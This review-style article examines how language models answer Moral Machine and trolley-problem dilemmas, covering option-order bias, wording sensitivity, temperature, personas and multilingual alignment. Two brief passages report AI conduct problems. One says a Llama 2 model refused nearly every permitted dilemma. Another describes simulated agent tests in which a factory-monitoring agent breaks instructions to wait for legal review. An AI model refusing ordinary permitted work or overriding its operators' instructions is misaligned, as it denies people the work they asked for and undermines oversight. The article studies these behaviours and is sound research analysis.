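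The paper is inconsistent about how the models treated pedestrians who broke the law. The logit model shows that the pedestrians' behaviour strongly affected GPT-4's choices. In the discussion, the researchers write that the models blamed jaywalkers, but they describe the decision tree as showing that GPT-4 sacrificed pedestrians who obeyed the law. The first reading is more plausible, and the second may come from a mislabelled variable.

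For *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026) collected 50,400 answers from nine models to four dilemmas. Only one dilemma involves a car with failed brakes. One person is on each of three roads ahead, and the model must choose whom to hit. In the other three dilemmas, the model must choose whom to pick up on a snowy night, rescue from the sea, or throw out of a sinking balloon.

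In the brake-failure dilemma, the models mostly chose to hit the eight-year-old rather than the 35-year-old or the 70-year-old. In the balloon dilemma, they mostly chose to throw out the 70-year-old. I doubt that the first result is a real reversal of the human preference for sparing the young, one of the largest human weights, because the models may have named the person to save instead of the person to hit. When asked whom to hit, they also picked the modestly dressed person, whom they tended to favour when asked whom to help.

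The order of the options is another possible cause. The paper lists the ages as 8, 35 and 70 and the styles of dress as modest, stylish and luxury, and its sample prompt follows a similar order. If every prompt did, the models chose the first option in the brake-failure dilemma and the last in the balloon dilemma. Xu, Zhu and Yan acknowledge that they didn't vary their prompts. They also had no human answers for comparison, so their study can't show whether the models' preferences are stronger or weaker than people's.

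### Why the weights differ

The best-supported explanation is that weaker models misread the dilemmas. It fits PaLM 2's false death counts and the improvement with model size. It also fits the finding that writing out the steps helps small models most and does little for the largest ones, since small models would benefit if their trouble is keeping track of who dies. This evidence is indirect. A simple direct test would be to ask each model, after every choice, how many people its chosen option kills, and then recompute the AMCEs using only the dilemmas where its count was correct. Misreading also can't explain the results for GPT-4, which exaggerates the human preference for saving more lives and so presumably counts well enough.

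Takemoto suggested that models exaggerate human preferences because training often rewards confident predictions. Such training would make a model's choices more consistent, which should enlarge all its weights but leave their order roughly unchanged. That matches GPT-4's results on species and number but doesn't explain why law overtakes age in the ranking. Nor can greater consistency explain why the preference for athletes reverses.

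Takemoto also proposed that models exaggerate because their training text is mostly Western. People in individualistic countries care more about saving the larger group, and countries differ widely. Ng and Kasneci give the AMCE for Japan as 0.374, the lowest of 130 countries. But *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* points out that the human benchmark is mostly Western too. A model that had learned Western preferences should therefore be close to the benchmark, and GPT-4 is well above it. A shared Western bias also doesn't explain why some models favour pedestrians and others passengers. Training data could matter in other ways, but most companies don't disclose what they used, and these studies couldn't vary it.

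The remaining possible explanation is safety training, in which developers teach a model to avoid harmful or discriminatory answers. It would explain why the larger Llama 2 model refused almost every dilemma. It could also explain the reversal on fitness and late GPT-3.5's indifference to age, since a model trained not to rank people by their bodies or ages might treat them equally or overcorrect. The strong preference for women over men is harder to explain this way, because a rule against discrimination would push that weight towards zero.

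The GPT-3.5 snapshots probably share the same underlying model. If so, later training alone moved the weight on obeying the law from 0.7 to zero. A more direct test would be to give the same dilemmas to a model before and after this training, as Grief-Albert and colleagues did with questions about the economy. The Moral Machine studies have mostly avoided untuned models because those models often fail to give a usable answer, so the effect of safety training on the nine weights is still unmeasured.

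## Do a model's weights survive changes in the wording of the question?

Takemoto used the same wording for every dilemma and labelled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2". If a model's answers depend on details like these labels, its trade-off weights partly reflect how the questionnaire was written. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) tested this by rerunning his experiment and changing details that shouldn't affect anyone's moral judgement.

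They began with the small Llama 2 chat model. With Takemoto's prompt, they got almost the same weights as he had. They then gave the model the same 50,000 dilemmas with the options labeled "(A)" and "(B)". Llama 2 nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its preferences reversed.

A respondent who always picks (B) ignores the content, so her AMCEs should be zero. Llama 2's were clearly different from zero, so Oh and Demberg suspected a problem with the dilemmas. They counted which groups appeared under each label and found that the groups under (A) differed systematically from those under (B).

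### How option-order bias distorts a weight

Option-order bias is a tendency to pick an option for its position or label, whatever it says. Suppose a model picks the first option regardless of content in a share b of dilemmas. In the rest it follows its own preference, which has an AMCE of a. Let q be the share of dilemmas in which the first option spares the favoured side. The survey then measures

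observed AMCE = (1 − b) × a + b × (2q − 1)

The table shows the result for a model with a bias of b = 0.2.

| How often the first option spares the favoured side | True AMCE of 0.6 | True AMCE of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time (random order) | 0.48 | 0 |
| Three quarters of the time | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Always | 0.68 | 0.20 |

A fixed option order can make a model appear to have a preference it lacks. If the first option is always "continue ahead", a model with no preference about swerving gets an AMCE of 0.2 for inaction, more than three times the human value of 0.06. Random order prevents this, though it shrinks every AMCE by the factor 1 − b.

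Takemoto's code did not balance which side of a comparison appeared under Case 1, except for the law. For each of the six character features, one side appeared there in about three quarters of the dilemmas. For intervention and relation to the car, Oh and Demberg counted about 24,800 dilemmas each, and the same side was under Case 1 every time. On these two features, a model's preference can't be distinguished from a bias toward one case. *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* notes that the human survey's website randomized which outcome appeared on the left, which avoided the problem.

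It is less clear which way a habit of choosing Case 1 distorts the results on intervention. In Takemoto's printed example, Case 1 is "continue ahead", so the habit would look like a preference for inaction. But Oh and Demberg list Case 1 under "action" in their count. They don't explain the label, but it may refer to the group that dies in Case 1, which only swerving could save.

### Which earlier findings are in doubt

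Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models "cannot be upheld", and that some may be artefacts of the task design. Their conclusion is convincing for some of the findings but too strong for others.

PaLM 2's results look the most doubtful. The code put humans, women, less fit people, smaller groups and people of lower status mostly under one label, and PaLM 2 favoured all five. Llama 2 favoured men, fit people, larger groups and people of higher status, who were mostly under the other label. The models may simply have tended to pick different labels, whatever their values. This would explain PaLM 2's odd preference for saving fewer people at least as well as misreading does. Takemoto published the answers, so anyone could check by comparing dilemmas that had the smaller group under Case 1 with those that had it under Case 2. Weighting the two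 arrangements equally would also give better estimates for all six character features, but it wouldn't help with the two features whose arrangement never varied.

Llama 2's small bias is a problem for this explanation. With the original prompt, the model chose Case 1 in only 53% of its valid answers. A uniform bias of that size would add about 0.03 to an AMCE, so the bias would have to be much stronger in some kinds of dilemma to explain Llama 2's larger preferences.

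GPT-4's preferences for humans over pets and for saving more lives are less likely to result from a bias toward one label. Both AMCEs were above 0.9, whereas a model that always chose the same label would get at most 0.5 on features with a three-to-one imbalance. GPT-4's preference for lawful pedestrians is also hard to explain by a uniform order bias, because such a bias could only have weakened that preference.

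bin Ahmad and Takemoto reused the first study's answers in their comparison of 52 models, so those entries have the same flaw. If the other models' dilemmas came from the same code, Gemini 1.5 Flash's switch between pedestrians and passengers may have been a change in its label habit.

### What happened on balanced data

Oh and Demberg rewrote the code so that each side was equally likely to appear under either label, then tested eight models. Two versions of OLMo, an open model, chose Case 2 in 96% and 99% of dilemmas and had AMCEs near zero on many features. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had clearer preferences, but on many features these differed substantially from those Takemoto reported. Oh and Demberg found no clear preference on fitness, so the apparent preference for unfit people in three of Takemoto's four models may also be an artefact.

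Even GPT-4 chose Case 2 in 64% of its valid answers. If the bias were the same in every dilemma, b would be 0.29 and every AMCE would be 29% too small. But GPT-4 had AMCEs above 0.9 in Takemoto's run, which would be impossible with a uniform bias above 0.2, so the bias was probably concentrated in dilemmas where the model had little preference.

Four of the open models then answered each dilemma in 16 versions, made from eight prompts and two sets of labels. Besides the original, the prompts did the following:

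- swapped the two labels
- swapped the two descriptions
- separated the parts of the prompt with double bars
- separated them with triple hash signs
- turned the instruction to answer in one word into a question
- asked which case was better "for you" instead of "for autonomous driving"
- told the model never to start its response with "I", which discouraged answers such as "I cannot choose"

Oh and Demberg also wrote control questions with an obvious answer, where one option killed a group and the other spared it without harming anyone else.

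| Model | Answers changed, "Case" labels | Answers changed, letters | Same answer in all 16 versions | Controls correct, "Case" labels | Controls correct, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 48% | 58% | 0% | 90% | 51% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 20% | 41% | 0.01% | 88% | 81% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 34% | 42% | 1.3% | 94% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 16% | 25% | 12.6% | 99% | 94% |

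The largest model gave the same answer to all 16 wordings in 12.6% of dilemmas. This is a strict test, since a model that guessed would do so in about 0.003% of them. Some of the wordings also asked different questions. A model could reasonably give one answer when asked which case is better "for you" and another when asked which is better for autonomous driving.

The largest model's stability also depended on the moral feature. For each feature, Oh and Demberg tested about 1,000 dilemmas in which the groups differed only on that feature. They counted an answer as changed unless the model made the same choice with the original prompt, the new prompt and the new prompt with letters. With random guessing, 75% of answers would count as changed. The second column below averages their published figures for the other six prompts.

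| Feature | Changed when labels were swapped | Average for the other six prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 54% | 10% |
| More lives or fewer | 73% | 14% |
| Higher or lower status | 77% | 40% |
| Fit or unfit | 80% | 56% |
| Young or old | 80% | 56% |
| Women or men | 89% | 67% |

Swapping the labels so that Case 2 came before Case 1 disrupted the model's choices on every feature. Oh and Demberg suggest that this order is rare in training data. Under the other prompts, the model fairly reliably saved the same side when the choice was between humans and pets or between more lives and fewer. Its choices on gender were close to random. Its answers on age often changed, which is worrying because people have a strong preference there.

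Because the larger models did well on the controls, Oh and Demberg conclude that these models can follow the task but fail at moral reasoning. But the controls are also simpler to read, with one group to track instead of two, so the failures could also come from poor reading. Order bias is another possible explanation, because the same bias can affect answers to a close dilemma much more than answers to an easy question. In the logit model, an order bias can act as a constant added to the gap between the two groups' scores. With a constant of 1, a model that is indifferent between the groups chooses the first option 73% of the time. A model that would otherwise spare one group 95% of the time spares it 98% of the time when it comes first and 87% when it comes second.

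### Newer models and other dilemmas

Oh and Demberg's models all date from 2024 or earlier. The most recent evidence comes from *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), which tested nine frontier models as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring a factory detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. Each dilemma came in five paraphrases and at five levels of stakes, and each model faced each combination 100 times.

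At one level of stakes, changing the paraphrase moved the rate at which a model took the action by 99 percentage points, though this was the largest shift among many comparisons and not a typical one. But no model behaved coherently across all three jobs, and doing well in one didn't predict doing well in another. Libert and colleagues infer that alignment can't yet meaningfully apply to such agents, but three scenarios are limited evidence for such a broad claim. Their results show that newer models still have the problem, but not how large it is in driving dilemmas, where there is still no comparable test of 2026 models.

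*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the models' verdicts, while retelling the story from a neutral first-person or third-person point of view altered 24.3%.

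Repeating a question unchanged gave a different verdict in 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model, so the effect of small edits was mostly noise. Oh and Demberg did not repeat unchanged questions, so some of their smaller effects may be noise too. New separators changed about 11% of the 70-billion-parameter model's answers. Replacing "Case 1" with "(A)" changed 20%, which is harder to dismiss as noise.

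*Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) reports that simple changes to the text or visual cues can also shift the moral judgements of models that process both text and images, as a model in a car would.

### Temperature, repetition and reasoning

The settings and format of a survey can change the results even when the description of the dilemma stays the same. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. At zero, the model always produces its likeliest word. If the whole answer is one word, temperature divides the log-odds of the choice:

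log-odds at temperature T = (log-odds at temperature 1) / T

A model that spares the young 80% of the time at temperature 1 does so 94% of the time at 0.5 and 72% at 1.5. Its AMCE is 0.88 at 0.5 and 0.43 at 1.5. The exchange rates don't change, because temperature divides all the coefficients by the same number. Takemoto ran each model at its default settings, so differences in AMCEs between models could partly reflect different defaults.

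Another setting restricts the model to its most likely words. Oh and Demberg set the limit at 0.9, so the model chooses only from the most probable words that together reach 90%. If a one-word answer has a probability of 92%, the model then gives that answer every time.

In the tests by Libert and colleagues, changing the temperature alone moved the rate of rule violations by up to 48 points. Randomness can also bring a model's choices closer to people's, as happened when *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) randomly switched off parts of the network while models answered Moral Machine dilemmas. Many models exaggerate human preferences, so randomness alone should produce some improvement. If a model with an AMCE of 0.9 flips a coin in a third of dilemmas, its AMCE drops to the human value of 0.6, even though it answers the other dilemmas exactly as before.

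Repeated sampling shows how consistently a model answers one version of a question. It also helps to identify fragile dilemmas. In the Reddit study, the more a model's verdict varied across repeats, the more often it changed after an edit. But the verdicts of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely varied across repeats, and repeating a question can't reveal a bias that affects every answer. For about 38% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after small edits but changed with the point of view.

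Forcing an answer can change which answer the model gives, as well as how often it gives one. When Oh and Demberg told Llama 2 never to start with "I", it changed 87% of its choices between the two cases, excluding dilemmas where it had previously refused to answer. van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared two structured formats with one that gave the model only the story and let it respond freely. The verdicts matched across all three formats in only 35.7% of cases. Some of the disagreement comes from sorting free responses into five verdicts, a task on which two human annotators agreed 66% of the time.

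Asking for reasons first doesn't reliably stabilize the verdict either. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found only 67.6% agreement between their structured formats, one of which asked for the explanation before the verdict. Their sample had equal numbers of each verdict, including "no one at fault", the least stable verdict, so agreement on ordinary posts is probably higher. They also found that models with extended reasoning were only slightly more stable. In the Moral Machine, reasoning brings small models' weights closer to human ones, but nobody has tested whether those weights then stay the same when the labels change.

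### 252 ways to simulate a sample

A researcher has to choose all these settings together. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data*, Cummins (2025) measured how much the choice matters, using attitude questionnaires rather than moral dilemmas. The human data came from 85 people who answered questions about whether the world is just and about their gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans.

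Cummins simulated these people in 252 ways. He used nine models, each run at either two levels of reasoning effort or four temperatures, and varied the amount of demographic information and the grouping of the questions in three ways each. A researcher could defend nearly all of these choices.

| Comparison with the human data | Human value | Range across configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between simulated and real scores, just world | 1 would be perfect | −0.27 to 0.36 |
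| Correlation between simulated and real scores, gut feelings | 1 would be perfect | −0.25 to 0.32 |
| Correlation between the two questionnaires | 0.26 | −0.26 to 0.71 |

Depending on the configuration, a researcher could have reported that belief in a just world is associated with preferring one group, preferring the other, or neither. Configurations that did well on one comparison often did badly on another, so there was no best one to recommend.

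Chance accounts for part of the spread in these correlations. A correlation among 85 people has a standard error of about 0.1. GPT-3.5's correlation was 0.24 at temperature 1, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. The difference between 0.24 and 0.00 is little more than chance would produce, but the full range, from −0.26 to 0.71, is too wide for chance to explain.

### People are sensitive to wording too

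People's survey answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. In the Moral Machine, for example, the written description affected people's answers. People also sometimes change their answers when asked again. A model whose answers vary might therefore be no less consistent than a person.

The models' weights are less stable than people's where the two can be roughly compared. Moving an outcome to the other side of the screen reversed none of the nine human weights, whereas relabelling the options reversed almost all of Llama 2's. Oh and Demberg also cite experiments in which typos changed models' survey answers, although people are known to be robust to typos.

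To estimate ordinary variation between groups of people, Cummins repeatedly drew two samples from his human data and measured the distance between their distributions of answers. On the just-world questionnaire, the average distance was 0.03, compared with 0.19 between the simulated and human answers. For gut feelings, the figures were 0.02 and 0.07. The distances between human samples reflect only sampling error, so they don't show how much rewording a question would change people's answers.

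Larger models may compare better with people. No one seems to have given people the 16 versions of the driving dilemmas, and the Reddit study had no human readers judge the retold stories. A change in point of view might sway human readers too.

### What counterbalancing and paraphrasing can fix

Counterbalancing means showing each option equally often in each position and under each label, so that a model's tendency to pick a certain position or label isn't mistaken for a moral preference. The two need to vary separately. When Oh and Demberg swapped only the labels, Mistral changed 10% of its answers, but when they swapped the descriptions, it changed 78%. They attribute this to a preferred label, but a preferred position fits the pattern better, since the model mostly chose the same position when the labels were swapped.

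Even when a survey counterbalances the order and labels of the options, the estimated weights are still too small, because some of the language model's choices depend on position or label instead of content. Adding position and label to the logit model as extra features estimates this bias and largely removes it from the other coefficients, but only if the survey varied both.

Paraphrases deal with the rest of the wording. Libert and colleagues calculate how much of the spread between paraphrases is real by subtracting the part expected from sampling:

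real variance = variance between paraphrases − p(1 − p) / n

Here p is the average rate and n is the number of answers per paraphrase. Suppose a model spares the young in 60%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 90% of dilemmas under five paraphrases, with 100 answers each. The variance between paraphrases is 0.0125, and sampling accounts for 0.0019 of it. The remainder is equivalent to a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, or 0.2 on the AMCE scale. The average AMCE is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.10. Treating the 500 answers as independent would give a standard error of 0.04.

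Cummins recommends reporting a specification curve, a chart that ranks the results from every defensible configuration by size. He also suggests registering the final configuration in advance, along with the ones the researcher tried and rejected. Both steps make it harder to pick a convenient result.

These tests don't show which wording is right. If a model takes an action 1% of the time under one paraphrase and 100% under another, the average of about 50% matches neither result, and a designer who uses that average in a cost formula gets a weight that depends on which paraphrases the researcher wrote. A stable weight can also differ from people's. A model that saved humans over pets in every version of every dilemma would pass all these tests and still exaggerate the public's preference. Researchers need human answers to find the configurations that match people, and in Cummins's data,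 answers from even the best of the 252 configurations were only weakly related to those of individual people.

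## Can a model answer as a particular person, country or language group would?

The Moral Machine's worldwide averages hide differences between countries. People in both Mexico and Japan tend to save the young, for instance, but the tendency is stronger in Mexico. A carmaker that wanted simulated respondents for both markets would need a model that reproduces this difference, not only the average.

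Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each and found three broad clusters. The Western cluster covers North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, China and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster includes Latin America and some countries with French influence. Compared with Western respondents, Eastern respondents cared less about sparing the young and people of higher status, and Southern respondents cared more. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. Ng and Kasneci point out that, for number, age and status, countries differ in the strength of a preference but not in its direction.

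This makes national weights deceptively easy to approximate. A model that ignored nationality and always reproduced the worldwide average would be fairly close to most countries. Comparing differences is a stricter test. If two groups A and B have human values h and model values m on some feature, we can calculate

ratio = (m_A − m_B) / (h_A − h_B)

A ratio of 1 means that the model reproduces the difference between the groups, and 0 means that it shows no difference. A ratio above 1 means that it exaggerates the difference, and a ratio below 0 means that it puts the groups in the wrong order.

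### Fourteen personas in the driving dilemmas

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a person with stated characteristics. In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) wrote 14 personas, a contrasting pair for each of age, education, gender, income, politics, religion and culture. Each prompt gave the persona in a line such as "You are a conservative person" before presenting a driving dilemma. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 2 chat model answered 10,000 dilemmas under each persona. Kim and colleagues measured the distance between each persona's nine AMCEs and those of the human visitors who fitted the same description. The table shows some of the results.

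| Persona | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | Valid answers from Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with all visitors) | 0.85 | 1.02 | 1.23 | 93% |
| Aged 32 to 75 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1.28 | 68% |
| Aged 18 to 21 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.32 | 42% |
| Man | 0.74 | 0.86 | 1.28 | 11% |
| Woman | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.18 | 17% |
| Conservative | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 7% |
| Progressive | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.26 | 36% |
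| Western | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.10 | 22% |
| Eastern | 0.72 | 0.69 | 1.18 | 33% |

Personas brought GPT-3.5's answers closer to people's in 13 of 14 cases, but they did so for GPT-4o in only 6. GPT-4o's average distance from people's answers across all 14 personas was 0.87, about the same as without a persona. Llama 2's answers stayed about as far from people's as coin flips would be, and its refusals make its figures doubtful.

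GPT-3.5's improvement probably doesn't reflect knowledge about the groups. Kim and colleagues found that some preferences in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 shifted the same way whatever the persona, for example towards saving pedestrians, fit people and people of higher status. Most people lean the same way on these three features, so almost any persona would have helped on them.

The distances also don't show whether a persona resembles its own group more than the opposite one. A persona's distances from two human groups can't differ by more than the distance between those groups, which is small. So if GPT-4o's progressive persona is far from real progressives, it must be about equally far from real conservatives.

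The distance between opposite personas is more informative. Age and gender made the most difference among people and politics made little, but in GPT-4o politics made the most difference, with the conservative and progressive personas 0.48 apart. The conservative persona tended to save people of higher status, and the progressive persona tended to save people of lower status. No human group showed this reversal. GPT-4o may have drawn on what conservatives and progressives typically argue about, such as authority and inequality, but those arguments are a poor guide to whom they want a car to spare.

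Kim and colleagues generated their dilemmas with Takemoto's method. If they also used his unbalanced code, a persona that only changed which label the model tends to choose would seem to have changed the model's values.

### Six nationalities at the trolley lever

*Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI* (Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues, 2025) combined 71 ages, six nationalities and two genders into 852 personas. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered three versions of the trolley problem as these personas. In the switch version, pulling a lever diverts the trolley from five people to one. In the loop version, the side track leads back to the five, so they survive only if the one person's body stops the trolley. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge.

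The human rates come from a survey of the same three dilemmas by the Moral Machine project. These are the shares that pulled the lever in the switch version, calculated from the published differences:

| Nationality | People | Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 86% | 95% | 93% | 80% |
| Brazilian | 84% | 91% | 97% | 21% |
| French | 91% | 64% | 100% | 20% |
| German | 85% | 83% | 68% | 62% |
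| Russian | 81% | 98% | 92% | 69% |
| Spanish | 86% | 80% | 85% | 31% |

The six human groups' rates lie within 10 percentage points of each other, while Qwen's span 60 points and the other two models' span more than 30. The French were the most willing of the six groups to pull the lever, but Mistral's and Qwen's French personas were the least willing.

Llama looks better on some pairs, but this could easily be luck, because its error on another pair is so large. Its French personas pulled the lever 8 points more often than its Russian ones, close to the human difference of 9.5 points. But its French and German personas were 32 points apart, almost six times the human difference.

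The prompt asked each model to assume an identity "with all the typical stereotypes of this persona", so the study can't show whether models stereotype people without being told to. The language of the prompt also changed with the nationality, so Qwen's French result could come from the French wording. It could also come from mistakes by the other language model that sorted the replies.

### Does a language bring out the views of its speakers?

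A researcher could also leave out the persona and ask the question in another language. Much of the Spanish text a model learns from was written by Spanish speakers, so asking in Spanish might produce answers that reflect their preferences.

*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) tested whether models' moral preferences in a language match those of its speakers. It used 6,500 dilemmas in ten languages, with the Moral Machine website's software and translations, and covered twelve models from five families. Five models gave too few usable answers, and three more chose roughly at random. The other four models' preferences varied by language but did not match those of the speakers. No model reproduced the three clusters that the languages form when grouped by the similarity of their speakers' preferences.

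Their result for the largest Llama 3 model, with 70 billion parameters, is suspicious. The model preferred to save pets over humans, fewer people over more, and people of lower status over those of higher status. Its typical error per feature was 0.67 on the AMCE scale, about twice that of the models that chose at random. We would expect roughly this error from a respondent who shares people's preferences but names the group to save when asked to name the group to hit. The prompt told the model only to choose one of two scenarios, so it could have made this mistake.

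The same model, Llama 3 70B, did much better in a study with a clearer question. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) ended each dilemma with an unfinished sentence about which group the self-driving car "should save". Llama 3 70B was one of the three models, out of 19, whose answers came closest to people's.

For their MultiTP dataset, Jin and colleagues wrote 460 English dilemmas about six of the nine features, leaving out law, intervention and relation to the car. They used Google Translate to produce versions in 107 languages and included both orders of the options, which gave 98,440 versions in total.

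Their misalignment score is a distance like Takemoto's, but it covers six features and uses sparing rates instead of AMCEs, so a gap of 0.1 corresponds to 0.2 on the AMCE scale. The highest possible score is √6, or about 2.45. Someone who flipped a coin would score about 0.54 against the worldwide human rates. Only the three best models scored below 0.6, so most of the models did worse than chance.

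Jin and colleagues expected models to be further from people in less widely spoken languages, but for most models they found no significant correlation between the score and the number of speakers. They see this as evidence against inequality between languages. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.58 in English, 0.68 in Spanish, 0.57 in Maltese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. However, a model that barely understood Maltese and answered by coin flip would score about as well as Llama did in English. The number of speakers is also only a rough guide to how much text in a language the model has learned from.

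Llama 3.1 70B's answers changed with the language of the prompt. One group of languages that produced similar moral preferences included English, Finnish and Chinese, and another included Hungarian, Kazakh and Uyghur. These groups bear little resemblance to the clusters found among human respondents. Translation quality or the model's grasp of each language may explain them better than the speakers' views do.

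Language is a coarse substitute for nationality. A model asked in Spanish gives the same answer whether the researcher is interested in Mexico or Spain. Vida and colleagues had to assign each language to the cluster with most of the countries where it is spoken, so they counted French as Western even though France belongs to the Southern cluster.

Newer evidence from ordinary survey questions supports the same conclusion. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked a multilingual model for civic and moral judgements in several languages and compared its answers with two large international surveys. The model's answers varied with the language but did not reproduce the moral differences between countries. They agreed most closely with those of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries.

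Naming a country in the prompt doesn't reliably make a model answer as people there would. In Ng and Kasneci's robot dilemmas, the models' ranking of the United States, China, Japan and Mexico barely matched the human ranking. The rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 when a model is right as often as wrong, was 0.09 over all prompts. Mistral Large had the highest, at 0.32.

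In about a quarter of the cases, the models always chose option A and treated the countries alike. Option A was always the larger, younger or higher-status side, so this could be option-order bias. To check for it, Ng and Kasneci lowered all the rates by the same amount. But a uniform reduction hardly affects a ranking, so this check can't reveal a bias that is stronger in one language than another.

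Only prompts with examples worded to match each country's known tendency consistently improved the ranking. Models can evidently follow such hints, but a researcher must already have the human data to write them.

### Stereotypes and missing variety

Models also make errors about countries when they predict people's values instead of playing a role. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, asked models to estimate the moral norms of 48 nations and compared the estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies and stereotyped others, especially those in the Middle East. An earlier version, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, found that GPT models particularly overestimated how much people value care and underestimated how much they value purity.

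Even a model that gets a group's average right may misrepresent the people in it, because the average doesn't show how opinion is divided. The division becomes visible when each person answers more than once. Suppose that respondents in a country spare the young in 75% of dilemmas, and that each of them answers two dilemmas about age:

| How opinion is divided | Save the young twice | Save each once | Save the old twice |
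|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans 75% towards the young | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| 75% always save the young, 25% always save the old | 75% | 0% | 25% |

A designer would want to know which row describes the real public, because in the lower row, a quarter of people consistently oppose a rule that favours the young.

If a researcher asks a model 10,000 times to answer as "a German", she gets one simulated German whose answers vary at random. At temperature zero, even that variation disappears when the same dilemma is repeated, and a model that leaned 80% towards humans over animals in every dilemma would save the humans every time. Jin and colleagues used this setting and criticized GPT-4o Mini for a lack of diversity because it always saved humans over animals, but that result doesn't show how strong the model's preference was. Recording the probability of each option, or sampling repeatedly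 at a higher temperature, would distinguish a mild preference from an absolute one.

To simulate lasting disagreement, a researcher needs many personas whose answers differ as much as people's do, and between the same groups. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that conservative and progressive GPT-4o personas would disagree over social status, while real conservatives and progressives mostly agree in these dilemmas. The total amount of disagreement could still match people's by accident, if exaggerated differences between the groups made up for missing variety within them.

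### Richer profiles and panels

A detailed profile should leave a model less room for stereotypes than a short label such as "progressive", which leaves it to fill in the rest of the person. *Simulated Subjects, Real Responses* (Karatuna, 2026), a master's thesis at Florida Atlantic University, used demographic details and personality measures to create a simulated counterpart for each of 514 people. The people and their counterparts, played by ChatGPT, answered seven dilemmas that Karatuna had written from scratch, so the model couldn't have learned the usual answers from the internet. The simulated participants replicated some aspects of human decision-making but missed its nuances.

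When each simulated person is matched to one real respondent, researchers can test whether the simulated person's answers predict that respondent's answers better than they predict a randomly chosen stranger's. If they don't, the profile adds nothing to the prediction, even if the two samples agree closely on average.

Group averages are easier to predict than individual answers because errors about individuals can cancel out. According to the Queensland University of Technology, Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants and gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents. It predicted the outcomes of many experiments surprisingly well. This is encouraging for estimating how a message changes average opinion in the United States, but it is weaker evidence about how well a model can predict differences between Mexican and Japanese drivers.

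For national differences in driving dilemmas, the best case comes from Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*. They described each of 20 countries through four personas based on the World Values Survey, a large international survey of attitudes. Three personas represented age groups and one the country as a whole. Their program works roughly as follows:

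1. It shows the model a MultiTP dilemma under each persona, with the options in both orders.
2. It reads how strongly the model leans towards each option and averages the log-odds over the four personas.
3. It pulls this average towards the mean of its earlier scores for the same country.

The method brought all seven open models tested closer to the national weights. The misalignment score fell by 10% to 24% for six of them and by 3% for the smallest. The score for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, fell from 0.45 to 0.35. Describing the country's values to Phi-4 in a single prompt had almost no effect.

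Most of this improvement remains even with the wrong country's profile. Dao-Sy and colleagues also gave the program the profile of a random country, or of the country least like the target. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this reduced the improvement of about 0.09 by at most 0.003. With the 14-billion-parameter version, it reduced the improvement of about 0.07 by about 0.02, so the choice of profile mattered more.

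Much of the remaining gain probably comes from less extreme answers, which the misalignment score rewards, as Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge. A respondent who sided with the majority in 70% of dilemmas, regardless of feature or country, would score about 0.25 against the worldwide human rates, even though she would favor humans over pets no more strongly than women over men. The program's third step moves its answers toward hers. It pools all six features, and by the last of the 310 dilemmas the pooled mean supplies 93% of the score.

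A better test would apply the ratio from the start of this section to every pair of countries with a clear human difference. The 70% respondent would then score zero, and a panel would get credit only for reproducing differences between countries.

### Training on human answers

Researchers can also show a model real answers from the group it is meant to represent. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a study in which adding examples from the World Values Survey to the prompt improved several open models' agreement with cultural values in multiple languages. It also describes CultureLLM, which researchers made by fine-tuning an existing model (training it further) on survey data. CultureLLM outperformed GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro by 8% to 9% and rivalled GPT-4. These 2024 results cover cultural values and related tasks, so we can't tell from them whether the models' trade-off weights would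 improve.

A model trained to give each country's most common answer will tend to leave out minority answers, even if it gets every majority right. Training on the full distribution of answers avoids this. Researchers who tried it with international survey data in 2025 brought simulated answers closer to the real ones.

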